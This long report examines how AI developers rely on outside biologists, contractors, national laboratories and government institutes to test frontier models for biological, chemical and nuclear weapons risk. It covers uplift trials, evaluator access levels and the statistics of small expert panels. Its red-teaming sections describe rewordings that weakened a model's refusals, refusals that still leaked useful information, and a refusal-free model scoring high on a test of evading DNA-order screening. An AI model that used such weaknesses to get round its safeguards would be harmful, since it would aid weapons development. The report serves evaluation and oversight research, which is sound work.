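OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports what OpenAI believed was the largest study at the time of whether an AI model helps people find information about biological threats. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half the internet alone. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the other participants with GPT-4 used the standard version.

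Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant under the stricter threshold OpenAI used to account for making many comparisons. OpenAI said the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects, which makes it hard to justify OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI itself warned that in safety testing, missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

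Gryphon's specialists also wrote the five tasks and the rubrics for this study, and one of its virologists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second outside expert and an automated grader checked the scores. Gryphon trained the participants and handled the ethics review, and Casagrande was a co-author. OpenAI provided the models and the training material on how to use them. The outside specialists shaped the evidence from start to finish as partners in OpenAI's study, so they could not also serve as an independent check on it.

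The study is now useful mainly as a record of method. GPT-4 had no web browsing or other tools, and most participants finished in about three hours. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach its "High" level for biological risk. In 2026 Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and those with Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet.

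The 12 people with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and none produced a complete protocol. The internet-only group had just six people. Even so, a developer can no longer cite the 2024 result as evidence that current models give little help. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic has said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that the evidence for its current models is "no longer certain".

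### What outside suppliers add, and how contracts fail

Contracts are most useful for specialties a developer needs only occasionally. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used two experts in chemical weapons defence who knew how such weapons are made. Few companies could keep both busy all year. Demand for such people is likely to grow because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, testers need more knowledge to judge a more capable model. Contractors also provide extra staff at busy times, and they can bring methods an AI company might not think of, such as having people who understand covert operations grade a biology test.

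OpenAI found its 2024 study expensive to run because of the participants, software and security it required. Ahmad and colleagues warn that people who spend their days thinking like attackers may suffer psychological harm, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

When a contract ends, the experts take much of what they learned about the model with them. The automated test they leave behind may not record why they chose its questions. Anthropic dropped one set of short computational-biology tasks because of new concerns about how they were specified and scored. Staff can repair such a test more easily if they can still ask the people who wrote it. Developers could keep more of this knowledge by paying for rejected questions, graders' notes and a few hours of later advice along with the finished test.

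Competing developers also share suppliers. Gryphon worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Casagrande said it was building tests with several developers. This spreads good methods and saves each company from starting from scratch, but it also spreads mistakes. If Gryphon misjudged which step in making a weapon is hardest, several companies' tests could share the error, and agreement between their results would look more reassuring than it should. Outside experts may also have research or business interests, and early access to a model can give them an advantage over their own competitors.

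A supplier can also change owners. In April 2024 Deloitte bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets, and Gryphon's team joined the much larger firm. Deloitte (2024) linked the purchase to its work for US health agencies, and Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024) described the aim as more government work on infectious disease. Neither source gave a price.

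The AI work continued under Deloitte, which graded Anthropic's 2025 trial and is named in the system card for Mythos 5.1 as one of the builders of the long virology tasks. The public documents do not show whether former Gryphon staff did this work, so a developer that valued particular people would have to ask. Deloitte also noted that accounting rules may prevent it from selling some services to companies it audits. An AI developer audited by Deloitte might therefore be unable to hire a team it could have hired when Gryphon was independent.

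In 2026, more than two years after Gryphon was sold, OpenAI still used the biological-risk questions it had built with the company when it assessed GPT-Rosalind-6.

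## How reliable is the judgment of an expert engaged for a few days?

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.5 before its release, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. SecureBio ran automated tests, and three of its biologists held open-ended conversations with the model for about 22 hours in total, an average of just over seven hours each. All three had PhDs, with a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. SecureBio published these details with its findings, so readers can see how much work supports each conclusion.

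### What SecureBio could and could not conclude

OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hazardous biology requests, but the model could still refuse them because of its training. The experts wanted to find out how readily it would answer high-risk questions and how extensive its knowledge was.

The experts learned a good deal about the model's scientific reasoning. In one conversation they gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched those in a real study that was still unpublished. It also interpreted two figures from that study correctly. An expert can check a model's answers against unpublished results in a few hours, and the model is very unlikely to have memorised those results. The experts also found that the model had misread a paper and kept defending its false conclusion until they pointed out the error.

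On dangerous topics, the model usually offered general ideas and withheld practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much the model would help a novice, but that experienced people could still use it to find bottlenecks and choose research directions. This was the experts' estimate, not a measurement of how novices and specialists performed.

The model's refusals made it hard to find the limits of its knowledge, especially in the virology specialties of two of the three experts. In an automated protein-design test, refusals left too few completed runs for firm conclusions.

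SecureBio also did not systematically test whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards, and said it was uncertain whether they would hold. Rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal, and some refusals still contained useful information. Because the filters were off, SecureBio could not say how often the public product would refuse.

After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended treating red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions, because red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show that there are none. Three experts were enough to show that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes revealed useful information. Finding no such cases would have been weak evidence that the refusals were sound.

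### A small panel and a close decision

Anthropic had to show that Claude Mythos 5.1 lacked an ability in order to place it below CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic had already called its decision to place the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, below the threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

In September 2026 an outside group reviewed the evidence Anthropic had published on Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But they objected that the decision depended too heavily on subjective work by a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemistry.

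The system card supports the number for chemistry, but its text gives no total for the panel, so "fewer than ten" remains the reviewers' estimate. More than ten people contributed to the human evidence if one includes participants in the crop exercise and the STEM Fellows at Anthropic who attempted to plan a novel weapon. But those people were not on the expert panel that rated the model's uplift.

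The chemists' split verdict shows how much one member can change the result of a panel of three. On Anthropic's uplift scale, the two favourable opinions each correspond to a 3, so the median of 3, 3 and 0 is 3. If Anthropic had recruited a second sceptic in place of one of the favourable chemists, the median would have been 0. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took three or more top scores as a sign of CB-2 ability. If applied to chemistry alone, that rule would require all three chemists to give the top score.

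It is also hard to tell why the chemists disagreed, because Anthropic asked each expert to rate a scenario that the expert had developed with the model. The sceptic may have marked more harshly, asked worse questions or chosen a harder problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sees a wider problem of this kind in developers' reports on biological risk. It argues that, except for question-and-answer benchmarks, the published tests come with too little information to show what the measured performance corresponds to.

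The reviewers also thought that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, might understate the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50, and they estimated that people had two to ten times the resources. The system card partly supports this. In another version of the test, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and the model did better on every measure. Because Anthropic changed all three conditions at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra time and tokens.

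Finally, the reviewers wanted an outside organisation to examine the non-public evidence and ask follow-up questions. The system card mentions outside experts, graders and test builders, but no outside organisation that assessed the whole case on CB-2. Access to non-public evidence can matter. METR's critical review of Anthropic's February risk report used non-public material that Anthropic had shared for that review, along with some from a previous one.

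### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the limits on outside evaluators into model access, information and time.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for evaluators by combining model access, information and time. With black-box access to the model, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and the ability to train it further on chosen examples. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal states. The information covers the training data, the set-up of the released product, the developer's own test results and the safeguards.

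| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including early checkpoints, a version without trained refusals, the model's written reasoning and control over filters | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds further training, the probabilities of output tokens and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
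| AL3 | Adds internal states and full access to the filters | Adds the contents of training datasets and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about what companies provide.

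SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 fell short of AL1 in at least two ways. It lasted six weekdays, and both checkpoints had trained refusals.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that fail. Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change while the evaluators are working. The April checkpoint that SecureBio tested scored 53.2% on a test of rare biological knowledge, but a later SecureBio comparison implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. A change in the model or in the test settings could explain the gap.

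More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Token probabilities, for example, save time by letting an evaluator get a precise result from fewer runs. But this mainly helps with automated tests. A virologist judging a laboratory plan gains little from token probabilities and much more from a model that doesn't refuse, which AL1 already includes.

In June, OpenAI provided a version of its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tried before on a test about evading the checks on DNA orders. The launch candidate refused the task outright, so testing only that version would have revealed almost nothing about the underlying ability.

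OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the most from the model. For its own evaluation, METR received a version without refusals, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide for outside assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026).

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after its release to a limited group. The model answered 99% of safe prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best performers. The test used a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't measure how long the safeguards would withstand someone trying to defeat them.

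Under its published principles, SecureBio asks for model versions without filters or safety training, discloses which versions it had and for how long, and says publicly when it thinks its access was insufficient. These disclosures help readers weigh a short assessment, but they cannot make up for tests that SecureBio had no time to run.

### Can the expert get the best from the model, and judge it?

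A biologist with no experience of language models may ask a capable one poor questions and conclude that it is weak. This risk seems especially high with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that it tends to extend whatever framing a user supplies, so poor questions lower the quality of its answers. It also gave optimistic plans and revised them readily when challenged, so an expert who never challenged it would see only the initial plans.

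Anthropic wrote that getting the most scientific help from a model remains "error-prone", even for researchers who have worked with such models extensively. A low rating from a short engagement may therefore reflect either the model's ability or the tester's skill in using it. A determined attacker with months to practise might get more help from the model than the rating suggests.

The expert may also know less than the model. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who took the test. On the fourth, the only person to beat it had answered just two questions in their own specialty. These results somewhat overstate the model's advantage, because many experts answered only some of the questions, and answering test questions is different from designing a virology project. The model also got about half the questions wrong on the Virology Capabilities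 Test, the main virology test. Still, an expert who would have gotten a question wrong cannot reliably grade someone else's answer to it.

This problem may also explain why the graders in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists'. Anthropic concluded that the model had closed the gap in expertise, but the result would look much the same if a gap remained that the graders couldn't see in a written plan. The specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, which is some evidence that a gap remained.

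Experts can still catch errors they would not have made themselves, but this takes time. Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation, according to Anthropic, but it occasionally misrepresents what a real paper found. Only someone who knows the paper or reads it can catch this. Testers also found calculations wrong by a factor of ten and numbers that turned out to be guesses. An expert with seven hours, as at SecureBio, can check only a few of a model's claims this closely.

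### How much can three experts establish?

Two simple calculations show what a developer gains by adding experts. The first concerns ratings. Suppose that several experts score the same set of answers, and let r be the reliability of one expert's scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the answers. The rest comes from harshness, mood and luck. The reliability of the average of k experts is then

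kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.4, the average of three experts' judgments has a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. With ten experts it is 4/4.6, or 0.87. The formula assumes that the experts are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If they all learned the same mistaken rule, averaging will not remove the error.

The second calculation applies when several experts look for a problem and none finds it. If p is the chance that a randomly chosen expert would find the problem, the chance that all n experts miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For three experts the bound is 63%, so even if all three find nothing, there could still be a problem that more than half of all such experts would find.

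| Experts | Reliability of their average rating, if r = 0.4 | Upper bound on the chance that one more expert finds a problem, if none has so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 14% |

Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 experts. This assumes that the experts work independently and come from the same pool as the next expert, with the same model, access and time. Three colleagues who share a brief and compare notes count as fewer than three independent experts. The bound also does not give the chance that an attacker would succeed, since an attacker may have more time or a different kind of skill.

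The assumption that r is 0.4 matters a great deal, and studies in other settings have found both lower and higher values. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. A single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth. Averaging the experts' ratings raised the first four to between 0.79 and 0.84 but the fifth only to 0.30, so hiring more experts helps little when they barely agree.

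At the other extreme, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored the same 100 items in *FUSE* (2026), half for the model's defence and half for the harmfulness of its answers. The reliability of a single expert was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. Averaging three experts' harm scores would raise the reliability to 0.94. However, the experts were scoring finished responses, which is easier to standardise than an open-ended conversation. They also agreed less well on the final verdicts, with kappa values of about 0.7. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

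### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Written rubrics and joint practice can make experts much more consistent. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), three security experts independently scored material about attacks on websites. On one scale, their agreement (kappa) was 0.22 to 0.41 in the first round and rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 after two rounds of calibration. The study sensibly does not count this as independent evidence of reliability, since people who discuss their scores tend to converge whether or not they are right. It relies instead on a fourth expert, who checked all 200 entries and agreed closely with the group. A developer could copy this design by keeping one qualified person out of the calibration sessions.

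Blind scoring is also practical. In *LabCompiler* (2026), which tested how well models repair and translate laboratory protocols, two biologists independently scored each sampled response without knowing which model had written it or what score an automated grader had given. Each had three to five years of relevant experience, so the method doesn't require leading specialists for every answer.

A rubric works best when it breaks a task into steps that an expert can check. For *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to a security breach, an expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the scores from three AI graders. The expert's scores agreed closely with theirs (kappa 0.94). This result may not carry over to CB-2, because it comes from only one expert and because plans for a novel weapon have no comparable list of known correct steps.

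Anthropic already gives its red teamers a written rubric, and the chemists still disagreed widely. It would be useful to have a second chemist score each transcript without seeing the first score. If both scored the sceptic's transcript near 0, the original scores probably differed because the conversations did, whereas a 3 from the second chemist would mean that the chemists marked differently. This would take a few extra hours per transcript but no further sessions with the model.

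Better scoring cannot make up for too few participants. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), two outside specialists helped the firm Nemesys Insights choose and weight the criteria for an uplift trial comparing a model called Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model. Because of the small sample and a significant outlier, the report concludes only that neither model offers novices material help. Even that conclusion is too strong, because a trial with so little data could at most fail to detect such help.

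*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for using samples as small as eight to ten people. Developers therefore cannot assume that an uplift trial will settle what a small expert panel leaves uncertain.

### Remedies that are still mostly proposals

A longer retainer would let the same expert judge successive models. A harsh marker will probably mark both models harshly, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. Anthropic has some evidence of this kind from biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 and rated the newer model equal or lower. SecureBio's experts likewise noticed that GPT-5.5 was more open about the limits of its knowledge than o3, an older OpenAI model.

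These examples show that repeat engagements are useful for comparison, but not that an expert with 20 days reaches a more accurate verdict than one with six. Charnock and colleagues give good reasons to expect this but did not test it. A developer could do so cheaply by asking a panel to record its ratings after one week and again after four. If the ratings rarely changed, the developer could spend the money on more experts instead of longer engagements.

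Anthropic found that better prompting and tools reduced some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, which indirectly supports training experts in elicitation, though gaps in the model's ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. Pairing biologists with language-model experts, as in the crop exercise, may be quicker than training the biologists, but the exercise did not measure how much the pairing helped because it had no comparison group of biologists working alone. Evaluators can also take advice from the developer, as SecureBio did when it accepted OpenAI's suggestions while keeping control of its methods.

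Transcripts from earlier tests could save a new expert from spending the first day on questions that others have asked. Charnock and colleagues include red-teaming transcripts only in the fullest level of information, because the transcripts may contain hazardous details. Reading them could also make experts less independent, since someone who has read ten failed attempts may try the same approaches or assume the model can't do the task. Developers could record experts' ratings from a first round without the transcripts, then share them for another round.

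## What do national laboratories, think tanks and biosecurity nonprofits add?

Developers cannot buy every kind of expertise. The people best placed to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous mostly work for governments, and secrecy laws stop them from sharing much of what they know with an AI company. Biology is more open, but a developer may still want to use a laboratory it does not own, or to get a verdict from an organisation with a reputation outside the AI industry. Institutional partners can provide these things, but the developer does not control their budgets or political oversight.

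### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to collaborate with the agency on evaluations. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the pilot included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic would not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity.

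Engineers cannot build a filter from findings they are not allowed to see. According to Anthropic, the NNSA therefore drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To protect its users' privacy, it tested the classifier on artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

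Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. In preliminary tests, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all queries correctly. These figures are a weaker guide to ordinary use than they seem. If every error was a missed weapons query, nearly three-quarters of the test queries were weapons queries, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless queries could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 4%, by the same 95% bound that applies to experts who find no problem.

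Real conversations are harmless far more often than the test prompts were. If one in 1,000 nuclear conversations were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, fewer than one in ten flags would be a real concern. Anthropic saw false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running.

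Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This objection works well against the fear that a chatbot will leak a secret document. It is weaker if a model can combine public facts into something a government would classify, and only people with clearances can check whether one can. The NNSA may well know the answer, but outsiders cannot use its findings to settle the argument.

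The agency was also a possible customer. By August 2025 it had spent over a year working with Anthropic on ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Testing and sales are easier to arrange together, since both need secure computers and staff with security clearances, but a dispute over one can disrupt the other.

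### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a contractor manages for the NNSA, has published much more about its work with OpenAI. It could do so because the experiment used a harmless task. OpenAI (2024) announced in July 2024 that experts and novices would carry out standard laboratory procedures with help from GPT-4o, including its voice and vision features. These procedures were a stand-in for more worrying work.

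The pilot the laboratory eventually published was smaller and had no expert group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a text-based reasoning model, and five had only the internet. The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

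Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reports that the laboratory contributed the experimental design and the biology, while OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. The laboratory paid for the study from its internal research fund, and its ethics board approved it. All the authors worked at Los Alamos.

| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
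|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues are careful to call the results only "consistent with" uplift. The laboratory was less careful in a news item five months earlier, where it said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

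The researchers' advice on how to run such studies is more useful than the result. They recommend a task that few people can finish without AI, because otherwise there is no room to measure uplift. They also recommend splitting the task into stages that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and measuring success with instruments instead of an observer's impression.

Their suggestion for sample size is less convincing. They propose a treatment group of about the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance of giving up would call for 100 people. But if AI leads to success in 1% of cases, there is still a 37% chance that none of the 100 people would succeed.

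Time is a bigger problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a study like this takes weeks to months, which is too slow to repeat for every model. The paper came out 17 months after the announcement, and by then OpenAI had newer models than o1. The researchers suggest that a consortium run one or a few large studies to find where AI helps people, then turn those points into automated tests for later models. A national laboratory would be well suited to running the large studies because it has the equipment, safety staff and an ethics board.

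### What government institutes can test

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the British government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Both were set up without legal power to demand access to a model before release, so they depend on agreements with developers.

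In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let it test their models for national-security risks before release, as Axios noted, and also provided for testing after release. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities. Because that work is unclassified, an agreement with CAISI cannot fully replace one with the NNSA.

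The British institute has a similarly wide remit, and its researchers test AI models for hacking ability and for help with chemical and biological weapons. In June 2025, OpenAI listed both institutes among the government bodies it worked with on biological risk. Anthropic says that for eligible outside tests, it uses settings that stop it from storing the testers' content. This matters to government testers because their questions can reveal what the government is worried about.

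The two institutes have found specialists in different ways. The UK institute hires many directly, including people from leading AI companies, and has offered technical staff more than usual civil-service pay. The US institute has relied more on specialists borrowed from other parts of government. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS taskforce, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. A borrowed weapons specialist brings a security clearance and current knowledge but answers to another agency, which may want the person back. Direct hires are easier to keep on one project, though AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can.

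Government institutes also have the advantage of public standing. They do not need a developer's fees, and their governments can act on their findings before they are published. But developers grant access voluntarily, so an institute that embarrasses a developer risks losing access to its next model. Governments can also change their institutes' priorities, as the UK and US did in 2025 when they removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

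### RAND's study of attack planning

RAND is a nonprofit think tank that does much of its work for the US government. It operates several federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) but is not one itself, so the conflict-of-interest rules for those centres do not automatically cover everything it publishes.

In January 2024 RAND published one of the first controlled studies of AI and biological attacks, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Small teams played hostile groups planning a fictional large-scale attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and there was no statistically significant difference between the scores of teams with a model and those without.

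The study tested models from 2023, so it is now out of date, and its null result covered only planning, not laboratory skill. It mattered a good deal at the time, however. Writing for SecureBio, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) cited it, along with OpenAI's study of 100 people, when they told NIST that the models of the time did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, though they added that the models were advancing rapidly.

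In 2025 two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, disputed this reassurance. They argued that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people normally get from experience, and that text can convey much more of it than assessors assume. They concluded that models already available could give useful guidance and that developers were underestimating the risk. RAND could publish this without a developer's permission because the models were public.

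Brent and McKelvey judged what models wrote but did not observe novices using it. A later laboratory trial did, and its results give some support to both sides. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that novices with AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of core tasks than novices with only the internet. But the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual steps. This is weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be, because the same people attempted many of the steps, but it is hard to dismiss as noise. None of these results covers 2026 models.

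### SecureBio, a test builder for several developers

SecureBio, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. It developed alongside the MIT research group Sculpting Evolution and expanded its technical team in 2023 as language models improved. Philanthropic grants, including some from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), have supported its work, so AI companies are not its only source of money, but it still depends on them for early access to models.

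In its advice to NIST, SecureBio set out most of the methods that it and others now use. Esvelt and colleagues recommended starting with multiple-choice biology tests, then adding open-ended questions that another model could grade, and finally practical tasks in a secure environment. They wanted developers to test models both with safeguards in place and with them removed. They also advised using large test sets and continuous scores, because a pass-or-fail score can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

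A nonprofit that serves several developers can test all of their models with the same questions, as SecureBio does in its regular comparison of models from ten companies. A developer cannot easily test its rivals' unreleased models, and those rivals would have little reason to trust the results.

As with Gryphon, one mistaken judgment at SecureBio could end up in several companies' tests. It could also reach the government, because SecureBio has advised the agency that now houses CAISI. Funders could reduce this risk by paying a second group to build tests from a different threat model.

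### Which partnerships survived the 2026 break?

In February 2026 the US government clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Anthropic would not drop its ban on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Within days the State, Treasury and Health departments said they had stopped, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026).

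The Pentagon formally declared Anthropic and its products a supply chain risk on 5 March (WYSU, 2026). The label could force other government contractors to stop using Claude. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition against the label in June and that a court case was still unresolved.

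Trump's feud with Anthropic affected the company's work with the NNSA, although it had nothing to do with how well the two had worked together. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Claude was then available at Lawrence Berkeley and across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers (Axios, 2026, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*). Both are Energy Department laboratories, so the review would have covered them too.

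| Partnership | Public evidence after the order of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic | Under review in March; not named in Anthropic's July list of outside testers |
| CAISI and Anthropic | Named in the July list |
| UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | Named in the July list; outside the reach of the US order |
| Los Alamos and OpenAI | The order concerned only Anthropic |

Anthropic's July list is the best public sign that the CAISI partnership survived, because it describes the company's work with both institutes on independent testing in the present tense. But this is only Anthropic's account, and it includes no dates or details of which models CAISI has tested since February. CAISI's work may have been easier to continue because it involves testing products rather than buying them.

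It is unclear whether the NNSA's work continued. The July list doesn't include the agency, but this is weak evidence that the work stopped, because Anthropic presented the list as examples. The classifier could keep running either way, since Anthropic had built it and already used it on some of Claude's traffic. But Anthropic could not replace the agency's judgment of new models or its help in updating the indicators when the threat changes. The UK institute could take over some biological or cyber testing if CAISI withdrew, but it would have no authority to share American nuclear secrets.

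Political decisions can also remove the experts. In February 2025 the government dismissed NNSA staff in a wave of federal job cuts and then tried to get them back. Jill Hruby, a former head of the agency, told Fortune (2025) that such posts typically require high-level clearances and training that can take 18 months or longer. She expected many of those dismissed never to return. A developer can usually replace a contracted biologist within weeks, but it cannot train or clear a replacement nuclear specialist.

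Developers can prepare for this by asking for results in a form they can keep, as Anthropic did with the list of indicators. They can also share what they learn. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would tell the Frontier Model Forum about its approach so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. If some of them did, the agency's specialists could keep testing those companies' models even while the government refused to work with Anthropic.

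## What do drug-trial contractors and federally funded research centres show?

The US government and the drug industry had to organise outside expertise long before AI developers did. Federal agencies created federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) because they wanted scientists who could have access to secret information without profiting from it. Drug companies hire contract research organisations (CROs) to run studies, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on the results when deciding whether to approve a drug. Both arrangements have detailed rules that AI assessment lacks, and some of those rules exist because a testing laboratory fabricated data.

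### Why the US government created FFRDCs

Contractors run federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) for the federal agencies that fund them. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratories, are examples. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), the centres give agencies research abilities that neither the government nor the private sector could supply effectively alone.

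An agency that hired the scientists itself would have to follow civil-service pay and hiring rules. An ordinary contractor may have a conflict of interest. A firm that helps the Air Force choose between two aircraft will see both makers' secrets, and could exploit them if it also sold aircraft. The agency could write a contract that bars the firm from selling aircraft, but a firm has little reason to give up its other business for a few months' work. It may do so in exchange for years of steady funding, which is roughly what an FFRDC receives for accepting such limits.

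Some of these relationships are decades old. The Center for Communications and Computing, which works mainly for the National Security Agency, dates from 1958, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 1967 a federal science council gave the centres their present name and set criteria that excluded organisations doing mainly routine testing or quality control.

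### What a centre gains and gives up

The rules are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how US agencies buy goods and services. A recent rewrite, the *FAR Overhaul*, moved them from section 35.017 to Subpart 35.4. Agencies apply the new text through temporary orders while formal rulemaking continues, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has required defence contracting officers to use the new text since 1 February 2026.

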